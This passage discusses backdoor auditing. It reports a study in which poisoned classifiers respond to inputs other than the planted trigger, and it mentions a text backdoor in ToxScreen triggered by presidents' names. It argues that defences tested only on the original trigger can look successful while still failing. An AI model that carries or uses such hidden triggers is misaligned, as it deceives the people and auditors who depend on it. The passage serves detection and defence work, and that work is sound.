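Tests of trigger recovery assume that each backdoor has one correct trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues challenged this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026). In poisoned image classifiers, they found inputs that look different from the planted trigger but shift the model's internal activity in the same direction and produce the same target label. ToxScreen's "Joe Biden" backdoor, which also responded to other presidents' names, is a related case in text.

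If this holds widely, auditors don't need to recover the exact trigger, because any input that activates the backdoor would expose it. Scoring only exact matches would then underrate some detectors. For example, ToxScreen's ranking counts a token that ranks above the planted trigger as a false lead, even though it might activate the same backdoor.

Repairs are also harder to verify when the trigger is unknown. Abad and colleagues applied two published defences that reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to roughly chance, but other inputs still produced the target label 63% to 87% of the time. If tested only with the original trigger, these models would have appeared repaired. A better test is to search the repaired model again for inputs that cause the behaviour.

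Such a search needs its own control, since a high success rate doesn't prove that an input uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues point out that an altered picture of a cat might be labeled "dog" because it activates the backdoor or because it has gained features the model uses to recognize dogs. They distinguish these cases by checking the direction of the internal shift, which they estimate from the known trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make this check, but experimenters can run the same search with the same effort on matched clean models and count only the additional success on the poisoned models as evidence of a backdoor.
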